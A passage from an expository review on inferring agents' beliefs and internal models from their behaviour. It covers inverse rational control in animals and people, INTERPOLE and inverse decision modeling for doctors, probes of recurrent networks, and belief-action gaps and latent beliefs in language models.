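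$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 100 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomises.

The same bound applies when the agent can't see the state, even in worlds where every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts without knowing that it has. Its only real decision is which outcome to commit to, and for that it needs the transition probability. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent in a world where everything looks alike could then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long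 might also break the result.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. Each offers a choice between only two sequences, such as one success or five failures in a row, and the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to $n$.

### From a standing model to a momentary belief

These theorems recover the rules by which the agent expects the world to change, which are different from its belief at a particular moment. A and B each have a fixed opinion about the accuracy of growls, but their beliefs about the tiger change with every growl.

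Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what bets can reveal about an agent's predictions after a given history. A fair bet pays the same prize for a correct guess, whether the guess is that an event will happen or that it won't. Nayebi proves with an example that two agents can make the same fair bets on everything and still assign different probabilities. After two left growls, both A and B would bet that the tiger is on the left, which shows only that each assigns this a probability above one half.

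The onlooker can learn more by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery that pays the same prize with a known probability $\lambda$, and repeating the offer for $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$. The fraction of offers on which the agent prefers the bet estimates its probability for the event. With ten lotteries, at probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, A prefers the bet every time and B eight times, giving estimates of 1.0 and 0.8 for beliefs of 0.97 and 0.84. Nayebi's theorem bounds the average squared error of the estimates, measured against the true probabilities, by $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ measures how much success the agent loses through bad choices. If the agent follows its own beliefs and the prize is worth the same to it in every state, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

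Nayebi also proves that an agent can't do well on such bets if its memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident answers. An agent that forgot whether the only growl it heard came from the left or the right would lose on average at least 41 per cent of the success it could have had. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise focuses on how an agent maps its history to memory rather than how it maps tasks to actions. These results show which histories a memory has to keep apart, but not which probabilities go with them.

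An onlooker with a fixed log has none of these tools. The log contains one action per moment, under goals that the onlooker didn't set and may not know. In the tiger game, the question that would distinguish A from B never comes up. Some logs include useful variation, such as a prize that changes from one game to the next, but the onlooker still has to assume how the agent values each prize.

An experimenter can ask the questions about transition probabilities at different times, because the agent's model of the world stays the same from one question to the next. The lottery questions are harder to ask because they all concern a single moment. If the agent is software, a programmer can save its state at that moment and put each question to a separate copy. If the agent is an animal, the experimenter has to recreate the same history in many separate games.

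That works only if the same history always produces the same memory. If A missed one growl in ten, its count after two left growls could be two, one or zero, with matching beliefs of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.50. With enough lotteries spread over enough games, the estimate would settle at 0.94, the average of those beliefs weighted by how often each occurs, although A would never hold a belief of 0.94. From the full pattern of choices, the onlooker could work out all three beliefs and how common each is, but not which one A held in a particular recorded game. For that, the onlooker needs a posterior over A's memory and an assumption that ties each count to a probability, such as that the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

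## What is recovered when the agent is assumed to update beliefs by Bayes' rule?

An onlooker who wants probabilities as well as a memory state can assume that the agent's memory is a belief, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule using its own model of the world. That model may be wrong, and the onlooker fits it to find out how. In the tiger problem, a free latent state could follow any transition that a network can learn, but a belief's transition has only one adjustable number, the accuracy $p$ that the agent attributes to its hearing, because each left growl multiplies the odds of "left" by $p/(1-p)$.

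Cognitive scientists call the same idea Bayesian inverse planning. The researcher models how someone with a given goal and belief would act, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal and belief from the actions. Suppose an animal walks past one feeding box to reach another. If it would do this with probability 0.9 when it thinks the first box is empty and 0.2 when it thinks the box is full, seeing it walk past raises the researcher's probability that it thinks the box is empty from 0.5 to 0.82. According to *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), later versions also model the limits of planning, such as partial plans and failed actions, and recent ones use language models to approximate how a person would act in a household.

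Inverse planning of this kind usually infers what an agent thinks or wants on one occasion. To learn the agent's lasting assumptions about how the world works, an observer needs to watch it on many occasions and model how its beliefs change between them.

### Inverse rational control

Xaq Pitkow, Paul Schrater and their colleagues developed inverse rational control for experiments with animals. They call an agent rational if it does the best it can according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong and the agent does badly. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) describes the method in three steps.

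1. The experimenter defines a family of POMDPs for the task. All members have the same structure but differ in a list of parameters $\theta$, which covers how the world changes, how reliable the observations are, and what rewards and actions are worth to the agent.
2. A computer solves the POMDP across the whole family, which gives a policy $\pi(a \mid b; \theta)$ for every $\theta$.
3. The experimenter finds the member of the family under which the recorded actions are most likely.

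If the recording includes the agent's observations and the belief update has no randomness, the third step is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid b_t; \theta), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t; \theta).$$

This is the agent's half of the likelihood, as before, except that the same few parameters now determine both the memory update and the policy. For example, changing the assumed accuracy of a growl changes both the belief after each growl and the best way to act on that belief.

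Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring beliefs and rewards together is in general ill-posed, and that solving it requires a sufficiently restricted family of agents. If the family contains the two tiger agents that behave alike, the method can't distinguish them.

### Two boxes of food

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The penalty is 0.3 of a food reward for opening a box and 0.4 for walking between boxes.

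Let $\gamma$ be the probability that food appears in an empty box at each step and $\epsilon$ the probability that it disappears from a full one. Apart from the effect of the colours, the belief that a box contains food changes by

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon)\,b_t + \gamma\,(1-b_t).$$

For the first box, the real rates were $\gamma = 0.15$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. Opening the box sets the agent's belief that it holds food to zero, since any food is now gone. Over the next three steps the belief rises to 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44, while the correct values are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37. The agent's belief eventually settles at 0.67, while the correct value settles at 0.75. The agent therefore overestimates the chance of food just after emptying the box and underestimates it later.

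When the agent reopens the box is evidence about both its belief and its costs. If it pressed the button as soon as the expected gain was positive, it would press after two steps, because 0.34 exceeds its cost of 0.3. An agent with the correct rates and a cost of 0.25 would also press after two steps, because 0.27 exceeds 0.25. Only the rest of their behaviour, such as how they respond to the colours, could distinguish the two agents.

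Wu and colleagues fitted their model to 5,000 time steps of a simulated agent's behaviour. They divided each belief into a finite number of levels and let it drift slightly at random between neighbouring levels, so the belief became the hidden variable of a hidden Markov model. They then alternated between inferring the beliefs and improving the estimate of $\theta$. The agent sometimes chose a slightly worse action, which made its choice probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$.

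The recovered parameters were close to the agent's real ones, with errors like those in the example. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real agent did, but its higher cost of pressing the button offset this. The inferred beliefs still correlated strongly with the real ones. A second agent built from the inferred parameters divided its time between locations much as the real agent did and waited about as long between presses. The method therefore recovered the agent's changing beliefs better than it separated the agent's assumptions from its costs.

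### Catching fireflies

Dividing beliefs into levels works for two boxes but is impractical when the belief covers many quantities at once, as in the group's second task, "catching fireflies". In this virtual reality task, a target flashes briefly on the ground, and the player has to steer to it and stop close by. The ground has no landmarks, only a changing texture that shows how fast the player is moving. A Gaussian belief about position, heading and two velocities takes 20 numbers to describe, so even ten levels per number would give $10^{20}$ grid points.

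Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, used neural networks instead. One network maps the belief and $\theta$ to an action, and another estimates how good that action is. Each training episode uses a new $\theta$, so the same two networks learn to act well in every world in the family. An extended Kalman filter updates the belief by treating the nonlinear dynamics as approximately linear around the current estimate.

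The experimenter can record where the player is but not what it perceives, because part of the noise arises in the player's own nervous system. Kwon and colleagues therefore draw 50 possible sequences of observations that fit the recording, compute the beliefs that each would produce, and choose the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_t \Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t; \theta\big) + \log \pi\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}; \theta\big)\Big].$$

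They then draw new sequences using the improved $\theta$ and repeat. Daptardar and colleagues had used only the most likely observation at each step, which left out the player's perceptual errors.

With 500 trials of 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the simulated players' real parameters. This amount of data is realistic because animals repeat the task hundreds of times. In Daptardar and colleagues' tests, the inferred beliefs about the firefly's position also closely followed the players' real beliefs.

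An onlooker can infer more from steering than from opening doors, because a wrong belief about the joystick and a dislike of effort lead to different patterns of error. In the simplest version, the player moves along a line and receives no observations after the flash. Suppose the player thinks that each push of the joystick moves it 1 metre, when the real distance is 0.8 metres. It will stop after 4 metres when the firefly is 5 metres away, and after 8 metres when the firefly is 10 metres away. A player with the right model but a strong dislike of effort would reach the near fireflies and give up on the far ones.

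### Monkeys and people

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, fitted the model to monkeys that played this game with a joystick. The conference abstract reports that the model captured the monkeys' behaviour, but gives no figures. In the fitted model, a monkey changed how much it relied on vision when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The second finding depends heavily on the choice of parameters, since a monkey that merely distrusted its own turning might also neglect targets to the side.

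*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic participants took more strongly curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. For any single parameter, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. A linear classifier that combined eight parameters separated the groups better. The most important parameter was how fast people thought a joystick movement would turn them. The autistic participants also had lower penalties for action.

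The errors in the parameters are correlated, as in the foraging test, so it makes sense to consider the parameters together. But a classifier with eight inputs, fitted to 39 people, could find some separation even between random groups, and the paper reports no test on people left out of the fit.

Neuroscientists can also look for the inferred beliefs in the brain. Pitkow's criterion, quoted in Medical Xpress (2020), is that the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations of them should change in parallel. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), from the same group, demonstrated the idea by recovering the internal model and neural dynamics of simulated agents.

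In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, recorded activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex predicted their next choices better than the true task variables did. This is consistent with the monkeys acting on their own estimates of reward. A direct test of inverse rational control would compare the activity with beliefs inferred from the monkeys' choices.

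### Beliefs without the best choices

Inverse rational control assumes that the agent chooses well given its beliefs. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, drop this assumption. Their method, INTERPOLE, also gives the agent its own transition and observation probabilities and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. But the policy is just a map that divides the space of beliefs into regions. Each action $a$ has a point $\mu_a$ in that space, and the agent tends to choose the action whose point is nearest to its belief:

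$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\kappa\lVert b - \mu_a\rVert^2}.$$

If a doctor's point for "test again" is at a 50 per cent probability that the patient is healthy, and the point for "declare healthy" is at 90 per cent, the boundary between them is at 70 per cent. A larger $\kappa$ makes the switch at the boundary sharper. The model doesn't contain a reward, so fitting it doesn't require solving a POMDP.

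Hüyük and colleagues first simulated a doctor who tests a patient repeatedly before giving a diagnosis. In the harder version, the doctor wrongly thinks the test rarely misses the disease, and so becomes too confident that the patient is healthy after negative results. The table shows the errors of five methods for this doctor. The first two columns are KL divergences, in thousandths.

| Method | Error in beliefs | Error in policy | Error in time of diagnosis |
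|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | – | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Imitation with a learned model of the world | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a learned model | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| IRL that learns rewards and world together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |

INTERPOLE correctly inferred that the doctor declared a patient healthy at about 90 per cent confidence. Imitation with a learned model put the threshold at about 70 per cent, because it calculated the doctor's beliefs from the test's real error rates. Yet the recurrent network, which does not represent beliefs, predicted the time of diagnosis almost as well as INTERPOLE, so comparing their predictions of behaviour would hardly have distinguished the two.

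INTERPOLE fits the probabilities the doctor assumes to the test results as well as to the doctor's actions, which biases the estimates towards the real probabilities. For a tiger agent with a strict threshold, the decision boundary can be adjusted to fit the agent's actions under any assumed hearing accuracy. The growls would then determine the estimated accuracy, and an agent that trusted its hearing too little would appear to trust it the right amount. In the simulation, either the finer pattern of the doctor's choices or the prior over parameters must have counteracted this bias.

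The medical data came from 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, whom doctors saw every six months. The model has three states (normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia), and the action is whether to order an MRI scan. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 for ranking visits with a scan above visits without one, where guessing scores 0.5. The recurrent network scored 0.61 and the other three methods 0.51 to 0.54. All of these scores are low. The study may have scheduled many of the scans in advance, in which case they would depend little on doctors' beliefs.

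Hüyük and colleagues also used the fitted beliefs to review individual cases. In 6.5 per cent of patients, a late scan immediately made the modelled doctor nearly certain of decline, which suggests that an earlier scan would have helped. About 19 per cent of scans seemed unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the belief much. All nine clinicians in a survey preferred the belief trajectories to the raw history of tests and actions, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a reward function. The survey shows that clinicians find the model readable, but what the doctors in the data believed is unknown.

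### A general frame, with room for bias

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats all these methods as special cases of one procedure. A planner $F$ maps parameters to behaviour, and an inverse planner $G$ maps behaviour back to parameters. The investigator fixes some of the parameters and infers the rest. Ordinary IRL fixes everything except the reward. The investigator could also fix the reward to represent what the agent ought to want, and ask how the agent falls short.

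They apply this to bounded rationality, the idea that agents have limited capacity to process information. Their agent gains reward but pays for complicated decisions, for departing from neutral assumptions about the world, and for large changes of belief. With $w$ for a possible model of the world, the solution has the form

$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto \tilde\pi(a)\,e^{Q(b,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \sigma(w \mid b, a) \propto \tilde\sigma(w)\,e^{K(b,a,w)/\beta}.$$

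Here $\tilde\pi$ is the agent's default behaviour and $\tilde\sigma$ its neutral view of the world. $Q$ is the value of an action, and $K$ is that action's value if $w$ is true. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how flexibly the agent departs from its default. If the default favours neither of two actions and one is better by 2 points, the agent chooses the better one 98 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 55 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 10$. A small positive $\beta$ makes the agent optimistic by giving extra weight to worlds that suit the agent. A third parameter, $\eta$, controls how readily the agent changes its belief.

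The main simulation is a generalised tiger problem in which a doctor loses 1 point per test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. Tests are right 70 per cent of the time. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive results, which justify a belief of 0.93. Two biased doctors stop after two, when the correct belief is 0.84. One is optimistic and overreacts to the evidence, while the other interprets it correctly but has a lower threshold for stopping. IRL makes them look alike. It estimates the ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a correct one as 2.7 and 2.6 for the two doctors, when the real ratio is 3.6. The bounded model, fitted to 1,000 simulated recordings, distinguished them, but only because the investigators had fixed the reward and specified the form each bias could take.

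Jarrett and colleagues also estimated how optimistic the doctors were in the Alzheimer's data. They report $\beta$ as 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75, and conclude that doctors are less optimistic about higher-risk groups. But behaviour depends on $1/\beta$. A difference of 1 point in $K$ raises the odds of the better world by 30 per cent for all patients and by less than 0.2 per cent for each of the three subgroups, so the doctors were practically neutral about all three. The estimates also depend on the reward that the researchers chose for the doctors.

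Kang and colleagues applied the same framework to 400 older adults who described how they would walk through a supermarket to buy ingredients. A language model converted the conversations into moves on a map. One parameter measures how strongly each person favours good moves, and four others describe effort, such as pauses and how much they say. In simulated data, these parameters distinguished two groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996, while summary statistics did no better than guessing.

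This model fixes the task and does not represent the agent's beliefs. If someone misread a map and walked efficiently to the wrong shelf, the model would treat the mistake as a poor choice among known options.

### Forgetting that looks like a false belief

Structure makes a latent state readable but limits which explanations the model can give.

| Method | What the modeller fixes | What the fit finds | Likely result of a wrong assumption |
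|---|---|---|---|
| Free latent state | the size and type of memory | a memory update and a policy | a state whose meaning is unclear |
| Inverse rational control | task structure, Bayesian updates, good choices | assumed world, rewards and costs | a false belief or preference |
| INTERPOLE | the possible world states, Bayesian updates | assumed world and decision boundaries | a false belief or boundary |
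| Inverse bounded rational control | the reward and the possible biases | the strength of each bias | a bias the agent doesn't have |

A model that doesn't assume Bayesian updating can usually fit a wider range of behaviour but needs more data. The tiny recurrent networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to beat the classical models, while Kwon and colleagues recovered several meaningful parameters from 500 short trials. That comparison favours the Bayesian approach, however, because their simulated players belonged to the model family that their method assumes.

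A Bayesian model can match an agent's actions even when the agent does not update by Bayes' rule. The tiger agent that remembers only its last two steps opens the right-hand door after hearing right, left, left. Consider a Bayesian agent that believes it hears the correct side with probability 0.85 and opens a door only when it is more than 0.9 sure where the tiger is. After the same growls, it would be only 0.85 sure that the tiger was on the left, so it would keep listening. If it also believed that the tiger changed sides one time in five between growls, it would give the first growl less weight. It would then be just over 0.90 sure and would open the door. This second Bayesian agent would act like the forgetful one after every sequence of growls.

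If the family of assumed worlds includes moving tigers, inverse rational control would therefore fit the forgetful agent perfectly and lead us to conclude that it believes the tiger moves. A free latent model would learn a state that distinguishes the last two growls, but it wouldn't show why older ones don't matter. Daptardar and colleagues point out more generally that a good fit doesn't show that a real agent belongs to the model's family.

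### Testing a belief that the modeller put in

The main objection to this approach is that the modeller chooses Bayes' rule, the list of world states and the meaning of each parameter before seeing any data. A fitted belief of 0.9 is therefore not evidence that the agent assigns probabilities at all.

Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not an account of what happens in a clinician's head. Hüyük and colleagues likewise say that INTERPOLE explains how an agent is effectively behaving, not its real intentions. These interpretations are enough for comparing doctors or spotting late diagnoses, but neither paper can then claim to have found the agent's actual belief.

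A better defence is to predict what the agent will do in a task that was not used in the fit. If the forgetful tiger agent could see a written list of all the growls, it could count them and would keep listening after right, left, left. An agent that really believed the tiger moves would still open the door, because it would still regard the oldest growl as out of date. An experimenter could therefore use this task to test between the two explanations of the same recording.

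Researchers have compared most of the fits described here only with behaviour in the task they came from. Wu and colleagues' second agent, for example, looked for food in the same two boxes. Chen's monkeys faced controls that behaved unexpectedly, but they sensibly changed how much they relied on vision. Predicting that change would require a model of how the monkeys learn as well as of what they assume.

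Another option is to rule out rival explanations one at a time. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* studied people who had to track a hidden state that sometimes reversed. When they interacted with the environment, they relied more on their earlier beliefs, as if they thought reversals were rarer. They responded to the evidence just as strongly, which suggests that they did not trust it less. Magnetic recordings showed that their brain activity represented evidence against their beliefs equally precisely whether or not they were interacting, which suggests that they did not filter it out. The assumption of rarer reversals explained the behaviour better than these alternatives.

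Other work tests whether Bayesian inference is a reasonable starting point. In *Tracking Uncertainty During Uncertain Tracking* (2025), people had to infer the number and motion of objects that were rarely visible. A probabilistic inference model captured their uncertainty well. This supports using such models for people in similar tasks, but an agent can also do well without calculating probabilities explicitly. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, recurrent networks learned to estimate future reward directly from observations, without being trained to form beliefs. Their internal states came to encode belief information, but only if the networks were large enough.

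## How do inferred beliefs compare with what is found inside the agent?

Pupil size and recordings from an animal's neurons give only indirect checks on a fitted latent state. An artificial agent allows a stricter check because researchers can read its whole memory state at every step and, if they designed the task, can often compute the correct belief.

### Probes

The usual tool is a probe, a small decoder that estimates a quantity, such as the agent's position, from the agent's internal activations. Researchers train the probe on examples where they know the quantity's true value, leave the agent unchanged, and test the probe on new examples.

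*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar et al., 2018) applied probes to recurrent networks trained only to predict future observations. In the simplest test, an agent moved at random around a square room and saw only an area five squares wide around it. The probe assigned a probability to every position and orientation. While the agent saw only empty floor, the probabilities stayed spread out, narrowing only as its past movements ruled positions out. When the top wall came into view at step 32, they narrowed at once to three neighbouring possibilities, then took another 20 steps to settle on one. The network's activations therefore encoded uncertainty about the agent's position and orientation as well as a best guess.

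A successful probe shows that the agent's memory contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose the tiger agent's memory held the total number of growls alongside the net count. A probe could read the total perfectly, yet the agent would open the same doors if the total were erased. To show that an agent uses information, a researcher has to change that information inside the agent and see whether the behaviour changes.

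The probabilities a probe outputs may also come from its training rather than from the agent. Tiger agents A and B run the same counter, but at a count of two A's belief is 0.97 and B's is 0.84, because B assumes its hearing is less reliable. A probe trained on the correct beliefs would output 0.97 for both. Its success on B would show only that B's memory distinguishes the histories that a correct belief distinguishes.

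### How much of the correct belief does an agent store?

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, avoided choosing a particular decoder by estimating mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Between the agent's memory state $m$ and the correct belief $b$, it is

$$I(m;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(m,b)}{p(m)\,p(b)}\right].$$

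These densities are unknown, so the researchers trained a separate network $F$ to give high scores to real pairs of memory and belief and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. Whatever $F$ is,

$$I(m;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[F(m,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{F(m,b)}\big],$$

and training raises the right-hand side as far as it will go. The estimate is a lower bound, like the ELBO.

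The agents were five types of recurrent network that learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action given the history. Nothing in their training referred to beliefs. In one task, a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start showed whether the treasure lay up or down after the crossroads, and the agent had to walk a long corridor before it could use that information.

With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 possible states before the end, so a memory that identifies the state exactly contains $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits of information about it. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. Information about the state and reward rose together during training, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest possible reward.

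Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy needs a minimum amount of this information, but the task itself needs much less. If the crossroads look different from the corridor, the agent only has to remember the sign, which is one bit. Nearly all the rest of the information is about how far along the corridor the agent is. This was useful for the networks' estimates of discounted rewards, which depend on the distance to the treasure. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating values usually takes a richer summary of the past than choosing the best action.

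If an agent always walks right and then turns the correct way, an onlooker can't tell from its behavior whether it knows its position. A machine would need to store only one bit to reproduce the agent's actions, but the agent's memory holds more than six.

The other tasks put the agent on a mountainside, where it senses only its altitude, with some noise. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. The exact belief has no closed form here, so the researchers approximated it with a particle filter. In the harder version, rewards rose sharply as the information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

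They then added variables that had nothing to do with the reward. Each drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. During training, the agent's memory gained information about the belief over the useful variables and lost information about the belief over the useless ones. In the maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

With four useless variables added to the maze, though, the network still stored more bits about them than about the maze, because four drifting numbers contain much more information. A probe could therefore find information that the agent has no use for.

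### Networks that learn only to predict reward

Recurrent networks can learn to encode beliefs without being trained to do so, as the previous section mentioned. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Jay Hennig and colleagues also tested how much that finding proves.

Their tasks came from experiments with mice. The animal smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10 per cent of trials bring no reward, and no cue distinguishes them from the others. The correct belief initially gives a probability of 0.10 that the trial is unrewarded. If no reward has come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, this probability rises to $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$, and after 2.8 seconds without a reward it reaches 1. The researchers trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units on each version to predict future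 reward, then tried to read the correct belief, a distribution over 25 states, from the networks' activity.

A linear probe explained 61 per cent of the variance in the beliefs when every trial brought a reward, and 67 per cent when some did not. Before training, it explained 38 and 41 per cent. Training on reward made the networks more belief-like, even though they had to predict only a single number.

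Yet networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, even though a probe recovered much less of the belief from them. An agent therefore doesn't need an explicit belief to do this task well. The large networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that computes beliefs by Bayes' rule. Both reproduced the pattern of dopamine activity in the mice, so those recordings can't show which kind of computation a mouse performs.

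A linear probe could read the beliefs even from an untrained network, provided its random connections were suitably scaled. A large random network retains traces of its recent inputs for a while, and the probe learns to combine them during its own training. Successful decoding therefore does not show that the network itself learned to compute the beliefs.

The difference between the trained and random networks was in how their activity changed over time. If no reward follows an odour, the correct belief returns to its resting state after 15 steps. The random networks that predicted reward best took about 200 steps to return to rest, whether after an odour or a reward. Every trained network took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward, as the correct belief does. For an outside observer, this suggests comparing a fitted transition model with the way beliefs change, as well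 as looking for a map from latent states to beliefs.

Hennig and colleagues suggest that one advantage of a full belief is that it suffices for any task in the same surroundings. An animal that looks for water one day and food the next may therefore have more reason to keep one than a network with a single goal. The tasks in their study also involved no choices, so the results don't show how an agent's own actions would affect what it stores.

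Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, studied an agent that must choose the best of two or three items and loses a little reward each time it takes a noisy sample of an item's value. The correct belief about an item is a Gaussian, and linear probes of the agent's internal activity recovered its mean and precision almost perfectly. The activity also changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Sampling the left item and then the right led to nearly the same activity as sampling them in the reverse order, and each further sample changed the activity less. Recordings from macaques' orbitofrontal cortex resembled the agent in one respect, since the value of the first picture a monkey looked at appeared before the value of the second. However, the recordings show only estimates of value, not how sure the monkey was of them.

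### When a decoded belief and an action disagree

Researchers can ask language-model agents what they believe. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared decoded beliefs, reports and actions in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received a drawing of the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. The study covers 3,194 decisions across 200 attempts.

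Nothing about the grid was hidden, so the probes measured how well the activations represent a state that the model could see. One set of probes used activations from the end of the prompt and another from the end of the reasoning. They decoded the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and their combined output is a distribution $\hat q$ over states. The researchers also inferred the model's preferences from its own choices, using a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning that compares the states one step ahead. With $g(s,a)$ for the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the belief–action gap is

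$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

It measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best action for an agent with that belief and those preferences. A related measure gives the value of knowing the state for certain before choosing.

In the tiger game, an agent with one action left might believe with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected value of about 6.7 points. Listening instead loses 1 point, so the gap between the two actions is about 7.7. If the agent knew the tiger's position, it could guarantee 10 points, about 3.3 more than opening the door is worth now.

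| Measure | Acting without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one square, new states | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Actions predicted from inferred preferences, new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

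Reasoning made the actions more consistent with the decoded belief but made that belief less precise. The better actions therefore didn't come from more precise information about the grid, at least not any that these probes could detect. The activations at the end of the reasoning may hold the chosen direction instead of the position.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. The inferred preferences predicted fewer than half of the agent's choices among four actions, so errors in those preferences may explain part of the gap. The model also samples its words with some randomness, which would leave a gap even in an agent that follows its belief. After the model reasons, the average gap is modest, with the best action roughly 1.3 times as likely as the chosen one under the fitted preferences.

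The reports give simpler evidence. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked, correctly said that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues picked these cases from the failures, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. They also asked the question separately, which may have prompted the model to look up something it had ignored when it acted.

Reports and probes also disagreed with each other. In 15 test states, the model always reported correctly which neighbouring squares were blocked, while the probes were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. The model's reports also rarely changed when its preferred action switched during reasoning. At least one of six reports about the current state went from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of 682 such switches.

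The researchers tested what controls the action by changing the model's reasoning and its activations. When they gave the model the start of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original choice. Editing the activations had much less effect. At a place where a probe could predict how decided the model was, pushing the activations towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations of the last 12 words or word fragments worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

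These edits support the general warning that changing a readable signal may not change behavior. But they targeted the choice of action, not the decoded position, so they don't show whether the model's representation of its position affects where it goes.

### One latent number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied language models using only their outputs. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they used 16 separate questions, of which three were about how likely the event was and 13 required a decision.

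Many of the decisions specified the stakes, either as a probability threshold, as how much worse one possible error was than the other, or as a bet. For example, a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness exceeds 20 per cent. If the gain is 2 points, the threshold is 33 per cent. A language model that consistently gives a patient a 25 per cent chance of being ill should accept the first bet and decline the second.

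Smolin and Wilder fitted a single latent number $z$ between 0 and 1 to all the answers about a case. The probability of a positive decision on question $j$ is

$$\log\frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{P(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

while the stated probability varies around $z$ itself. The parameters $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for all cases. The restriction on $\beta_j$ means that a higher $z$ must always make a positive decision more likely. Without such limits, one real number could encode any pattern of answers. Letting $z$ have two dimensions did not noticeably improve the predictions.

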